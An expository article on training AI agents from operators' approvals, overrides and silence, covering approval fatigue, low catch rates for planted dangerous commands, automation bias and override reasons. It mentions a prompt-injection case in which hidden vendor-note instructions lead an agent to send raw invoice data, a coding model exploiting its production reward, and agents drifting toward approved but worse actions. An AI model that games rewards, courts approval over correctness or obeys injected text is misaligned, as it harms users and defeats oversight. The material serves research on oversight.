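# Biases in training AI agents on operator overrides, approvals and silence

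## How operators' responses become training data

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, restarting a server or recommending a drug. Many agents work under a person who sees what they propose and can accept it, change it or stop it. Developers have begun to collect these reactions and train the next version of the agent on them. The data cost little and come from real work. But people's reactions depend on how long an action takes to check, how the agent presents it and how busy they are, as well as on whether the action is right, and an agent trained on those reactions learns from all of these influences.

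Builders of search engines and recommender systems had a similar problem with clicks. To correct for it, they borrowed counterfactual methods from statistics, which estimate what would have happened if the system had shown or done something else. With agents, these methods can estimate what operators would approve, but even an accurate estimate of approval can still be a poor guide to what is correct.

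The *operator* is the person who supervises the agent's actions and can approve, change, stop or undo them. An *approval* is the operator's explicit acceptance of a proposed action, and an *override* is a rejection, replacement, interruption or reversal. *Silence* is the absence of any evaluative response, whatever the cause. The operator may be satisfied, for example, or may be away. The *outcome* is what the action achieved. *Friction* is the effort, delay, risk or annoyance the action causes the operator, regardless of whether the action is correct. A correct code change that takes forty minutes to review has a good outcome and high friction.

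Developers also draw on *implicit feedback*, behaviour that they read as a judgement although nobody gave it as a rating. One example is copying a chatbot's answer. This signal is ambiguous because, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, a user may be satisfied with an answer and still not copy it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns on the job, proposes learning from purchases, edits, returns and cancellations, but acknowledges that behaviour is "itself a biased signal". A response can also differ greatly from the eventual outcome, as when a purchase looks like a success on the day of the sale but the customer later returns the item.

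### One record in the log

Training on operators' responses starts with a log, and what a developer can learn from it later depends on what each record contains. A useful record has six fields. The right-hand column describes an invented incident on a company's servers.

| Field | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | $x$ | Checkout page has returned errors since 09:14 |
| Proposed action | $a$ | Restart the service with more memory |
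| Propensity | $p$ | 0.5 |
| Operator's response | $r$ | Approval |
| Executed action | $e$ | Same as proposed |
| Later outcome | $y$ | Errors return after four days: not solved |

The log needs a separate field for the executed action because it differs from the proposed action when an operator overrides the agent. If the agent proposes a restart and the operator makes a different repair, the recorded outcome is the result of that repair, and the log has no outcome for the restart.

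*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines nearly the same record for software that advises clinicians. Its record contains the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's decision (accept, modify or reject), the action the clinician took and the patient's later outcome, such as blood pressure after 30 days. It also identifies the clinician and the payment contract in force, both of which can go into the context $x$. It has no field for propensity.

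This omission matters because a propensity is easier to save when the agent acts than to reconstruct afterwards. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team of the coding company Cursor, describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent samples each action from a probability distribution that depends on the task and everything that has happened so far. This distribution is the agent's *policy*. The policy that produced the data is the *logging policy*, $\pi_0$, and the propensity is the probability it gave to the action the agent took, $p = \pi_0(a \mid x)$. Language models assign probabilities to exact strings of text, but many strings can amount to the same repair, and each has a minute probability. A usable propensity will therefore often be the probability of a kind of action, and the developer has to decide what the kinds are.

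Designers also have to decide what to record as the operator's response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that trains a code-completion model on its users. The editor reports a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as not accepted when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user edits something else. A programmer who spends eleven seconds reading a good suggestion is therefore recorded as not accepting it.

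### Three routes from response to training

In an invented example, an agent handles server incidents by proposing either a quick patch or a root-cause fix. The patch solves 60% of incidents when carried out, and operators approve it 98% of the time because it is three lines long. The fix solves 90%, but operators approve it only 70% of the time because it takes long to review. The fix is the better action, even if every override leaves the incident unsolved. In that case, assuming approval is independent of whether the particular repair would work, proposing the fix solves 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of incidents and proposing the patch solves 0.98 × 0.60 = 58.8%. The agent begins by proposing each half the time.

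The simplest way to train on the responses is to keep only the accepted examples and have the model imitate them. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Bowerbird* (2026), a paper on coding agents, calls "the standard recipe for agents". In that paper, the filter checks the final result of the task. If an operator's approval replaces that check, the filter passes whatever operators accept. Out of 100 patches and 100 fixes, 98 patches and 70 fixes pass, so a model that imitates those examples proposes the patch 98/168 = 58% of the time. If the developer then collects new data from the retrained model and filters again, the odds in favour of the patch grow by a factor of 1.4 with every round. After ten rounds, the agent proposes the patch 97% of the time.

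Filtering discards the overrides. A developer can instead keep every record and weight it, so that training makes some actions more likely and others less likely. With a weight of +1 for an approval and −1 for an override, the average weight is 0.96 for the patch and 0.40 for the fix, and one round of training raises the patch's share of proposals from 50% to 71%. Weights can depend on more than the response. Singh and colleagues propose scaling the weight of a clinician's choice by an estimate of the clinician's skill in that branch of medicine, so that an expert's refusal counts for more than a novice's.

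An operator's edit to a proposal provides still more information for training, since the edited version can serve as an example to imitate, as the preferred version in a pair, or as the basis for a score. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses algorithms for these uses and finds that none is always best, though a simple combination of them worked best in experiments in two domains.

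In reinforcement learning the response becomes a number, the reward, and training adjusts the model to make the expected reward as large as possible. The model tries actions, and those that earn more than the average become more probable. RLinf's system works this way, with the user's Tab key as the reward and no separate model of human preferences in between. Let $q$ be the share of incidents in which the agent proposes the patch. If an approval earns 1 and an override 0, the expected reward is

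$$0.98q + 0.70(1-q) = 0.70 + 0.28q,$$

which is largest when the agent always proposes the patch. The share of incidents that its proposals would solve is $0.90 - 0.30q$. Over the course of training that share falls from 75% to 60%, while the approval rate climbs from 84% to 98%.

So in this example, filtering, weighting and reinforcement learning all move the agent in the same direction, at different speeds. A developer could use $y$ as the reward instead of $r$, and here it would work much better. But $r$ is attractive because it arrives quickly and nobody has to measure anything.

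### Cursor's production loop

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives the fullest account of Cursor's training on users and describes how the company updated Composer, its own coding model.

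Their cycle begins in the editor, where software turns users' actions into signals. Data pipelines gather billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from interactions with the current model and convert them into rewards. The team then uses these rewards to adjust all of the model's weights and runs the updated version through evaluations, including the company's benchmark CursorBench, to catch serious regressions. If the results are good, the team releases this new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users, whose responses are used in the next round. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed keeps the data on-policy, meaning that the model in training is the same, or nearly the same, as the one whose actions the users saw. Data from older versions would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

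Training involves users because, as Jackson and colleagues put it, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Even so, most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulation, where the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes rewards for correct, succinct and well-engineered code. User responses supplement these more direct checks, and the evaluations before each release are a further safeguard. Those evaluations would stop an agent like the one with the patch and the fix only if they included incidents that a patch fails to solve. Composer did learn to exploit its production reward in at least two ways, which the team caught and corrected.

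Responses also reach models by less direct paths. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes an outer loop in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comments and A/B tests (comparisons of two versions on live users) guide the choice of evaluations, training tasks and rewards for the next model. Distorted responses can therefore affect a model even when none is used as a reward. The raw interactions can also be used as training text. Cursor states that Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned partly from trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording developers' work with agents.

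GitHub's policy from April 24, 2026 is also to train on individual subscribers' interactions with its coding assistant Copilot unless they opt out (The Decoder, *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026*). In support, the company cited an internal trial in which training on Microsoft employees' data raised acceptance rates. The invented incident agent's acceptance rate would also rise, even as it solved fewer incidents. Better evidence comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which the Qwen Team, the developers of Alibaba's language models, trained coding agents on user feedback and measured the result on benchmarks. Scores rose significantly on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one, so users' responses do carry information about quality. The Qwen Team nonetheless regards every such signal as a proxy for what people intend,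 and expects the gap between the two to widen as training optimizes for the proxy.

### Noise and bias

Jackson and colleagues call their training objective "noisy" and report that progress shows only with large batches of data. Noise is error that averages out over many records, such as the variation that arises because some operators are stricter than others or because some incidents happen during an outage. For an approval rate $q$ estimated from $n$ independent records, the typical size of the error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. With 100 records of the root-cause fix, the estimate of its 70% approval rate is typically off by 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 records by less than half a point.

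Bias does not shrink as records accumulate. The fix's approval rate is 20 points too low as a measure of how often the fix solves an incident, and the patch's is 38 points too high. A million more records would leave both figures where they are and only make the developer more confident in them. Whether an error counts as bias depends on what the number is supposed to measure, because 70% is a good estimate of how often operators approve the fix.

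Singh and colleagues give a medical example, which is also hypothetical. SGLT2 inhibitors cut hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%, and guidelines recommend them for certain patients. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care doctors override a recommendation to start one because they doubt their ability to manage it. A system that treats every override as evidence of a bad recommendation would stop making it. Responses from another 500 doctors with the same training would reinforce the error.

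Even carelessness introduces some bias. If operators press the wrong button one time in twenty, whatever the action, the expected approval rates become 93.2% for the patch and 68% for the fix, and collecting more data does not recover the original rates. This bias is fairly harmless because it narrows the gap between the two actions without reversing their order. The dangerous biases are those that affect one action more than another, as friction does.

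### Counterfactual questions

A counterfactual question concerns the response or outcome that a different action by the agent would have led to in the same situation. Let $r(a)$ be the response that action $a$ would get in a given incident and $y(a)$ the outcome it would produce. If a patch and a fix are both available, there are four such values. When the agent proposes the patch and the operator approves it, the log records $r(\text{patch})$ and, eventually, $y(\text{patch})$, but both values for the fix stay unknown. When the operator overrides the patch and carries out the fix instead, the log records $r(\text{patch})$ and $y(\text{fix})$.

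No log can show how an operator would have responded to a different proposal in a single incident, but average responses can be estimated over many incidents. If the agent chooses between a patch and a fix at random with equal probability, the incidents in which it proposes a fix are on average like those in which it proposes a patch. The average response to the fixes therefore estimates how operators would have responded to fixes in the patched incidents. If the agent rarely proposes fixes, inverse propensity scoring can correct for this by giving each fix more weight.

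The same reasoning applies to responses $r$ and outcomes $y$, but the two actions rank in opposite orders. A developer who estimates responses without error gets 98% for the patch and 70% for the fix. Estimating outcomes gives 60% and 90%, but someone has to check days or weeks later whether the incident came back. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer, by contrast, receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

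## What an approval says about an action

A developer who trains on approvals treats each one as a sign that the action was good. The strength of that sign depends on how often the operators also approve bad actions. If they approve harmful commands as readily as harmless ones, their approval is no evidence that a command is harmless.

The usual measure of such evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Let $c$ be the catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous actions that operators override, and let $f$ be the share of harmless actions that they override. The likelihood ratio of an approval is then

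$$\frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{harmless})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{dangerous})} = \frac{1-f}{1-c}.$$

By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that an action is harmless by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. An override multiplies the odds that the action is dangerous by $c/f$, which is how many times more likely an override is when the action is dangerous than when it is harmless. An approval's value depends mostly on the catch rate. Even if operators never override a harmless action, they must catch half of the dangerous ones for their approval to double the odds that an action is harmless, and nine in ten for it to multiply those odds by ten.

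### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Experimenters can't measure $c$ from an ordinary log, because nobody has labelled the dangerous actions in it, but they can measure it by planting dangerous actions themselves. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, reports a large test of this kind. Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, most of these decisions are made by a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers.

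The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

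Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed only 6 that testers blocked. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for tasks.

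With 1,053 testers, chance would typically move the 13.6% by only about one percentage point. The setting is a bigger worry, because testers had no code of their own at risk and some may have reasoned that nothing they approved in a test environment could do harm. On the other hand, the planted command was plainly dangerous, and real ones are often harder to recognise. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

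Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify a change to its product. The announcement does not give the share of harmless commands that either side blocked in the experiment. Catch rates alone are not enough for a comparison, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic also conceded there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

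Some evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may have chosen manual approval for their riskier work, which would produce a gap even if they reviewed well.

### How far an approval moves the probability

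Suppose that 1% of proposed actions are dangerous. This figure is invented, and the calculation that follows combines a catch rate from paid testers with an override rate from production, so it illustrates the reasoning and does not estimate the risk of any product. If operators override 13.6% of dangerous actions and 2.9% of harmless ones, they override 3.0% overall, in line with the production figure. The probability that an approved action is dangerous is then

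$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.864}{0.01 \times 0.864 + 0.99 \times 0.971} \approx 0.89\%.$$

The probability that the action was harmful was 1% before the approval. An override raises it to about 4.5%, a much larger change than an approval makes, although most overridden actions are still harmless. The same calculation with the early and late catch rates gives the other two rows.

| Catch rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Danger after an approval | Danger after an override |
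|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in the session) | 1.17 | 0.86% | 5.6% |
| 13.6% (all sessions) | 1.12 | 0.89% | 4.5% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 1.02 | 0.98% | 1.7% |

The last row assumes that tired operators override harmless actions as often as before. If they also override harmless actions less often, by the same proportion as harmful ones, a late override is as informative as the average one and still raises the probability of harm to 4.5%. A late approval provides almost no information in either case, since it leaves that probability at 0.96%.

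For training, the counts are more informative than the percentages. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are dangerous, and a filter that keeps only approved actions keeps about 86 of those 100.

Collecting millions of records does not reliably make up for the weak evidence each approval provides. If six operators judged the same action independently and all approved it, the odds of danger would roughly halve. But operators who read the same prompt are likely to miss the same things, so their judgments would not be independent. A large log can easily separate a command that operators approve 97% of the time from one they approve 86% of the time, but approval rates also depend on how much effort an action takes to review. In the invented server incidents, operators approved the correct root-cause fix only 70% of the time because it took so long to review. Ranking actions by approval rate would put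 a dangerous command with an 86% approval rate above that fix.

### Why reviewers approve bad actions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

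These are errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes them from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Supervisors of agents are prone to both. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate web pages, supervisors focused on the path the agent had chosen and lost track of the rest of the page.

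*Approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts, is a recognised weakness of this kind of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called it a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation, and that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to induce it.

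However, fatigue cannot explain most of the failures in Anthropic's experiment. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, when they had little reason to be tired, and about 95% later. Some of the early misses may reflect automation bias or indifference to an artificial task. Others may be due to the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 31 of the incidents partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

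OpenAI's researchers have seen the same problem with Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both. The team built an automatic reviewer. To measure how often it would interrupt users, they tested it on actions that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. They used constructed cases to test whether it stopped dangerous actions, which was sensible because agreement with people who approve nearly everything is poor evidence of safety.

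Confidence does not separate good approvals from bad ones either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with basic or better Python skills each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the visible checks. Participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

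Time spent on the task was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though the repair itself presumably accounts for some of the difference. Logging review time with each approval may therefore provide more evidence than the approval alone. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that seeing the agent fail makes people vigilant only briefly.

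### Reviewers who catch more

Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, so an approval had a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

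That average covers very different cases. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 1.07 when measured against the call and 4.6 when measured against the post. The call is also hardly dangerous, and a user might well welcome it, so some approvals of the call were not mistakes from the user's point of view.

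Yan's results also give some reason to doubt that fewer prompts would restore attention. For a second group, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions automatically, and participants answered prompts only for the other 10. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, a slightly higher share than the group that answered all 18. But the sessions lasted only a few minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up.

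The information shown in an approval prompt has a clearer effect on what operators approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The fullest quoted the user's original restriction, linked the relevant earlier steps and stated their combined effect. Each person judged 12 actions, half of them unsafe. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions with the simplest prompt and 24.2% with the fullest. For safe actions, the rates were 91.7% and 85.8%.

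| Study | Harmless or required actions approved | Dangerous or overreaching actions approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Likelihood ratio of an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers and production combined | 97.1% | 86.4% | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 | 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | 5.4 |

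An approval had twice the value with the fuller of Hossain and colleagues' two prompts, while the value of an override stayed the same. With the fuller prompt, participants rejected more unsafe actions but also more safe ones, and their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the gain came from showing more information, since a plain chronological log of the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. The fuller prompt brought them down further, to 24.2%, but that difference could be due to chance.

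### High approval rates and harmless prompts

The 97% figure may reflect the fact that most prompts are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic says that most are probably for safe, routine commands. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible in a sample of about a million agent actions. A model made that judgement, and it isn't a count of dangerous actions, but it suggests that a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything (99% of proposals, if 1% were dangerous).

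The reply is right, and it means that an approval rate cannot show how well people review. If $\pi$ is the share of dangerous proposals, the approval rate is

$$A = (1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi(1-c),$$

one observed number that depends on three unknown ones. Suppose that 3% of proposals are dangerous. An operator who catches all of them and overrides nothing else approves 97%, and every approved action is safe. An operator who rejects 3% of proposals at random also approves 97%, and the approved actions are exactly as dangerous as the rest. The case against permission prompts rests on the catch rate.

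The same ambiguity affects field data. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments on the code fell by 22%. The reviewers may have stopped looking closely, which would lower $c$, or the agents may have improved, which would lower $\pi$ and justify the extra approvals.

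Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since reviewers have less to comment on when they find nothing wrong. Stronger evidence is that approval rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, whereas improvements in the agents should have reached all reviewers at about the same time. Still, we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right without a measure of the code's quality.

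Developers should be slow to assume that an approval reflects justified trust. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A system that learns future permissions from these approvals would treat some rushed decisions as evidence of trust. Some operators also approve quickly because they intend to step in later. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without asking more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. An approval from such a person may mean only that the agent can carry on for now.

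Harmless prompts also make the dangerous ones harder to catch, because people miss a target more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people who label images. In one of its studies, when 10% of images contained the target, the average person missed more than half of the targets, and pooling up to seven judgements per image did not lower the miss rate. This is a reason to distrust the higher catch rates in the table above, which come from studies where unsafe actions were common. Half of the actions in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe and 7 of the 18 in Yan's overreached, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session.

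### Plans and permission prompts

Operators reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. The most that anyone can learn about anything from a response is its entropy, the average uncertainty resolved by seeing it. For a yes-or-no response with rejection rate $p$, this is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. A response to a permission prompt therefore gives at most 0.19 bits, and a response to a plan gives at most 0.96, about five times as much.

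This is only an upper limit, since approvals from an operator who rejected 39% of plans at random would reveal nothing about which plans were wrong. Anthropic reports no catch rate for plans, and people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of plans are wrong and that operators reject 80% of the wrong ones and 21% of the right ones. They would reject 39% overall, and an approval would lower the probability that a plan is wrong from 30% to about 10%. With the 13.6% catch rate from the permission-prompt experiment, an approval could lower that probability only to about 27%, even if operators never rejected a right plan.

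Plan reviews are probably more informative, because a plan describes a goal in ordinary language that operators can compare with what they wanted. It also comes before the work starts, when changing direction is easy. A permission prompt shows one command, often in the middle of other work. In the server example, an operator might approve each restart of a failing service without much thought, but object to a plan to restart it every four days. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before they start. It also hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

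However, approval of a plan does not show that every action that follows is acceptable. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note with hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The plan was sound, and the request names an approved recipient and an ordinary-looking file, so an operator could reasonably approve both the plan and the request and still release the raw data.

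## What an override says about an action

An override is usually more informative than an approval, but it is far from proof that the action was wrong. In the calculation for dangerous commands, about 95% of the overridden actions were harmless. Operators rejected those actions for other reasons, and developers who train on overrides need to know which reasons indicate a fault in the action.

Medicine has good records of the reasons for overrides, because hospital software often makes doctors give one. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient" from the list of reasons,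 so they were postponing a decision rather than rejecting the treatment. In typed comments, doctors noted that one patient had reacted badly to the drug before and another was on the way to the emergency department, and one doctor wrote "done" because the work was already finished. Despite the overrides, doctors who saw the alerts placed orders that matched the recommendations more often than doctors who did not (49.9% against 34.6%).

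People override coding agents for equally mixed reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%, a workflow reason such as a duplicate or superseded change in 31.2%, and no visible reason in the rest. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes only 3% of 600 rejections to an incorrect implementation. Reviewers had abandoned another 38%, which is closer to silence than to an override. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32%, users supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

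These differences can distort a comparison between agents. In Peralta and colleagues' data, reviewers rejected 46% of the pull requests from the coding agent Devin and 29% of those from OpenAI's Codex. But among the rejections that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 24% of Devin's and 48% of Codex's were for clear failures. If those shares hold for all the rejections, about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's were rejected for a clear failure. The large gap between the two agents disappears, but many rejections had no visible reason, so it is still unclear which agent fails more often.

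### Five reasons to override

Singh and colleagues sort clinicians' overrides into five types by cause, and each type updates a different part of the system. The clinical examples below are theirs, and the server examples are invented.

| Type | Clinical example | Server example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the doctor that they do not take their medication, and the chart does not show it | The operator knows that a colleague is moving the database | The information the agent receives |
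| Judgment | An experienced internist rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The operator reads the same logs as the agent and expects a restart to lose data | The estimated value of the action |
| Workflow | The doctor has no time to counsel the patient during this visit | The operator has no time to review a long repair | Neither model: leave the record out of the preference data |
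| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's sign-off | The company forbids restarts during business hours | The agent's description of local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient elsewhere | The operator has never repaired this kind of database | The estimate of the operator's capability, perhaps with an offer of help |

Only a judgment override directly lowers the estimated value of the action. In the server example, operators overrode the root-cause fix because of the time it takes to review, so these overrides are the workflow type. If the developer could identify and remove those records, the fix would no longer rank below the quick patch.

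Operators rarely label their overrides, so Singh and colleagues suggest inferring the type from several clues. A doctor who rejects the same kind of recommendation for every patient may lack the skill to carry it out, while a doctor who rejects it for one patient more likely knows or sees something particular about that patient. Choosing a smaller dose of the same drug instead suggests context or judgment, and switching to a different course of care suggests a protocol or a lack of capability. Their classifier would assign each override a probability for every type, since many overrides do not clearly belong to one.

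Asking for a reason is more direct, but the answers depend on the options offered. The list in Samal and colleagues' alert had no option for doctors who did not feel able to start the treatment, and many people would hesitate to choose that option even if it were listed. People often give no reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback from the reviewer in 67.9% of the rejected pull requests it sampled.

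### One label for every override

Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, describe a simpler scheme for a system that recommends repairs in data-centre networks and learns from its operators. They call an override a "high-fidelity signal of misalignment" and give it the maximum loss of 1, whatever the operator's reason. An explicit endorsement has a loss of 0.

The system keeps a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for each scenario and makes its recommendation only if the score is above a threshold. After each response it updates the score by

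$$S \leftarrow S + \eta\,(t - S),$$

where $t$ is the target, 1 for an endorsement and 0 for an override, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a sound repair has a score of 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.7. If operators override the repair three times because of a temporary ban on maintenance, the score falls to 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.66, and the system no longer recommends it.

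Over many responses, the score approaches the average target. If 70% of operators override a repair and 30% endorse it, the score settles around 0.3, which is below every threshold the system can choose. That score measures the repair's quality only if operators override it solely because it is wrong.

Gaikwad and Doke defend that assumption for their own setting, where operators log an explanation with each override and formal investigations after incidents expose false ones. The deployed system also received only 16 overrides in 12 months, so engineers could examine each one by hand. That defence doesn't extend to a coding agent with millions of users. Their simulations don't test the assumption either, because the simulated operator overrides only when the system's score is far from the true preference. Gaikwad and Doke acknowledge that unreliable feedback could reinforce bad behaviour,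 and they leave how to weight different operators to future work.

### Suppression bias

Singh and colleagues' main example shows how a fixed label can remove good recommendations. Their software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, the heart-failure drug discussed earlier, to three clinicians. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, so she refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, also early in her career, accepts without much thought, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the internist's response provides much evidence about whether the drug is right for this patient.

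With more clinicians like the nurse practitioner, overrides outnumber acceptances, as in the earlier example where 35 of 50 doctors overrode the drug recommendation. Singh and colleagues call the result *suppression bias*, the systematic loss of correct but difficult recommendations because most people who receive them cannot carry them out. Once the software stops recommending the drug, it stops collecting the responses that could correct the mistake. The loss is greatest for complex treatments that guidelines support but many generalists avoid, where advice would be most useful.

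Arguably, a recommendation nobody can carry out isn't correct. For a clinician who cannot start the drug safely, referral may be the better choice. Singh and colleagues respond by keeping the recommendation and adding support, such as a list showing that the patient's test results are within range and a schedule for raising the dose. This works if information can solve the clinician's difficulty. The objection is weaker when an agent does the work itself, since the operator then needs only enough skill to judge the proposal.

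### Weighting operators by capability

To prevent suppression bias, Singh and colleagues weight each response by the operator's capability. Let $V(x,a)$ be the value of the proposed action $a$ in context $x$, and let $e$ be the action the operator carried out instead. The probability that an operator prefers $e$ to $a$ is

$$P(e \succ a \mid x,\kappa) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[V(x,e)-V(x,a)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa)=b_0+b_1\kappa.$$

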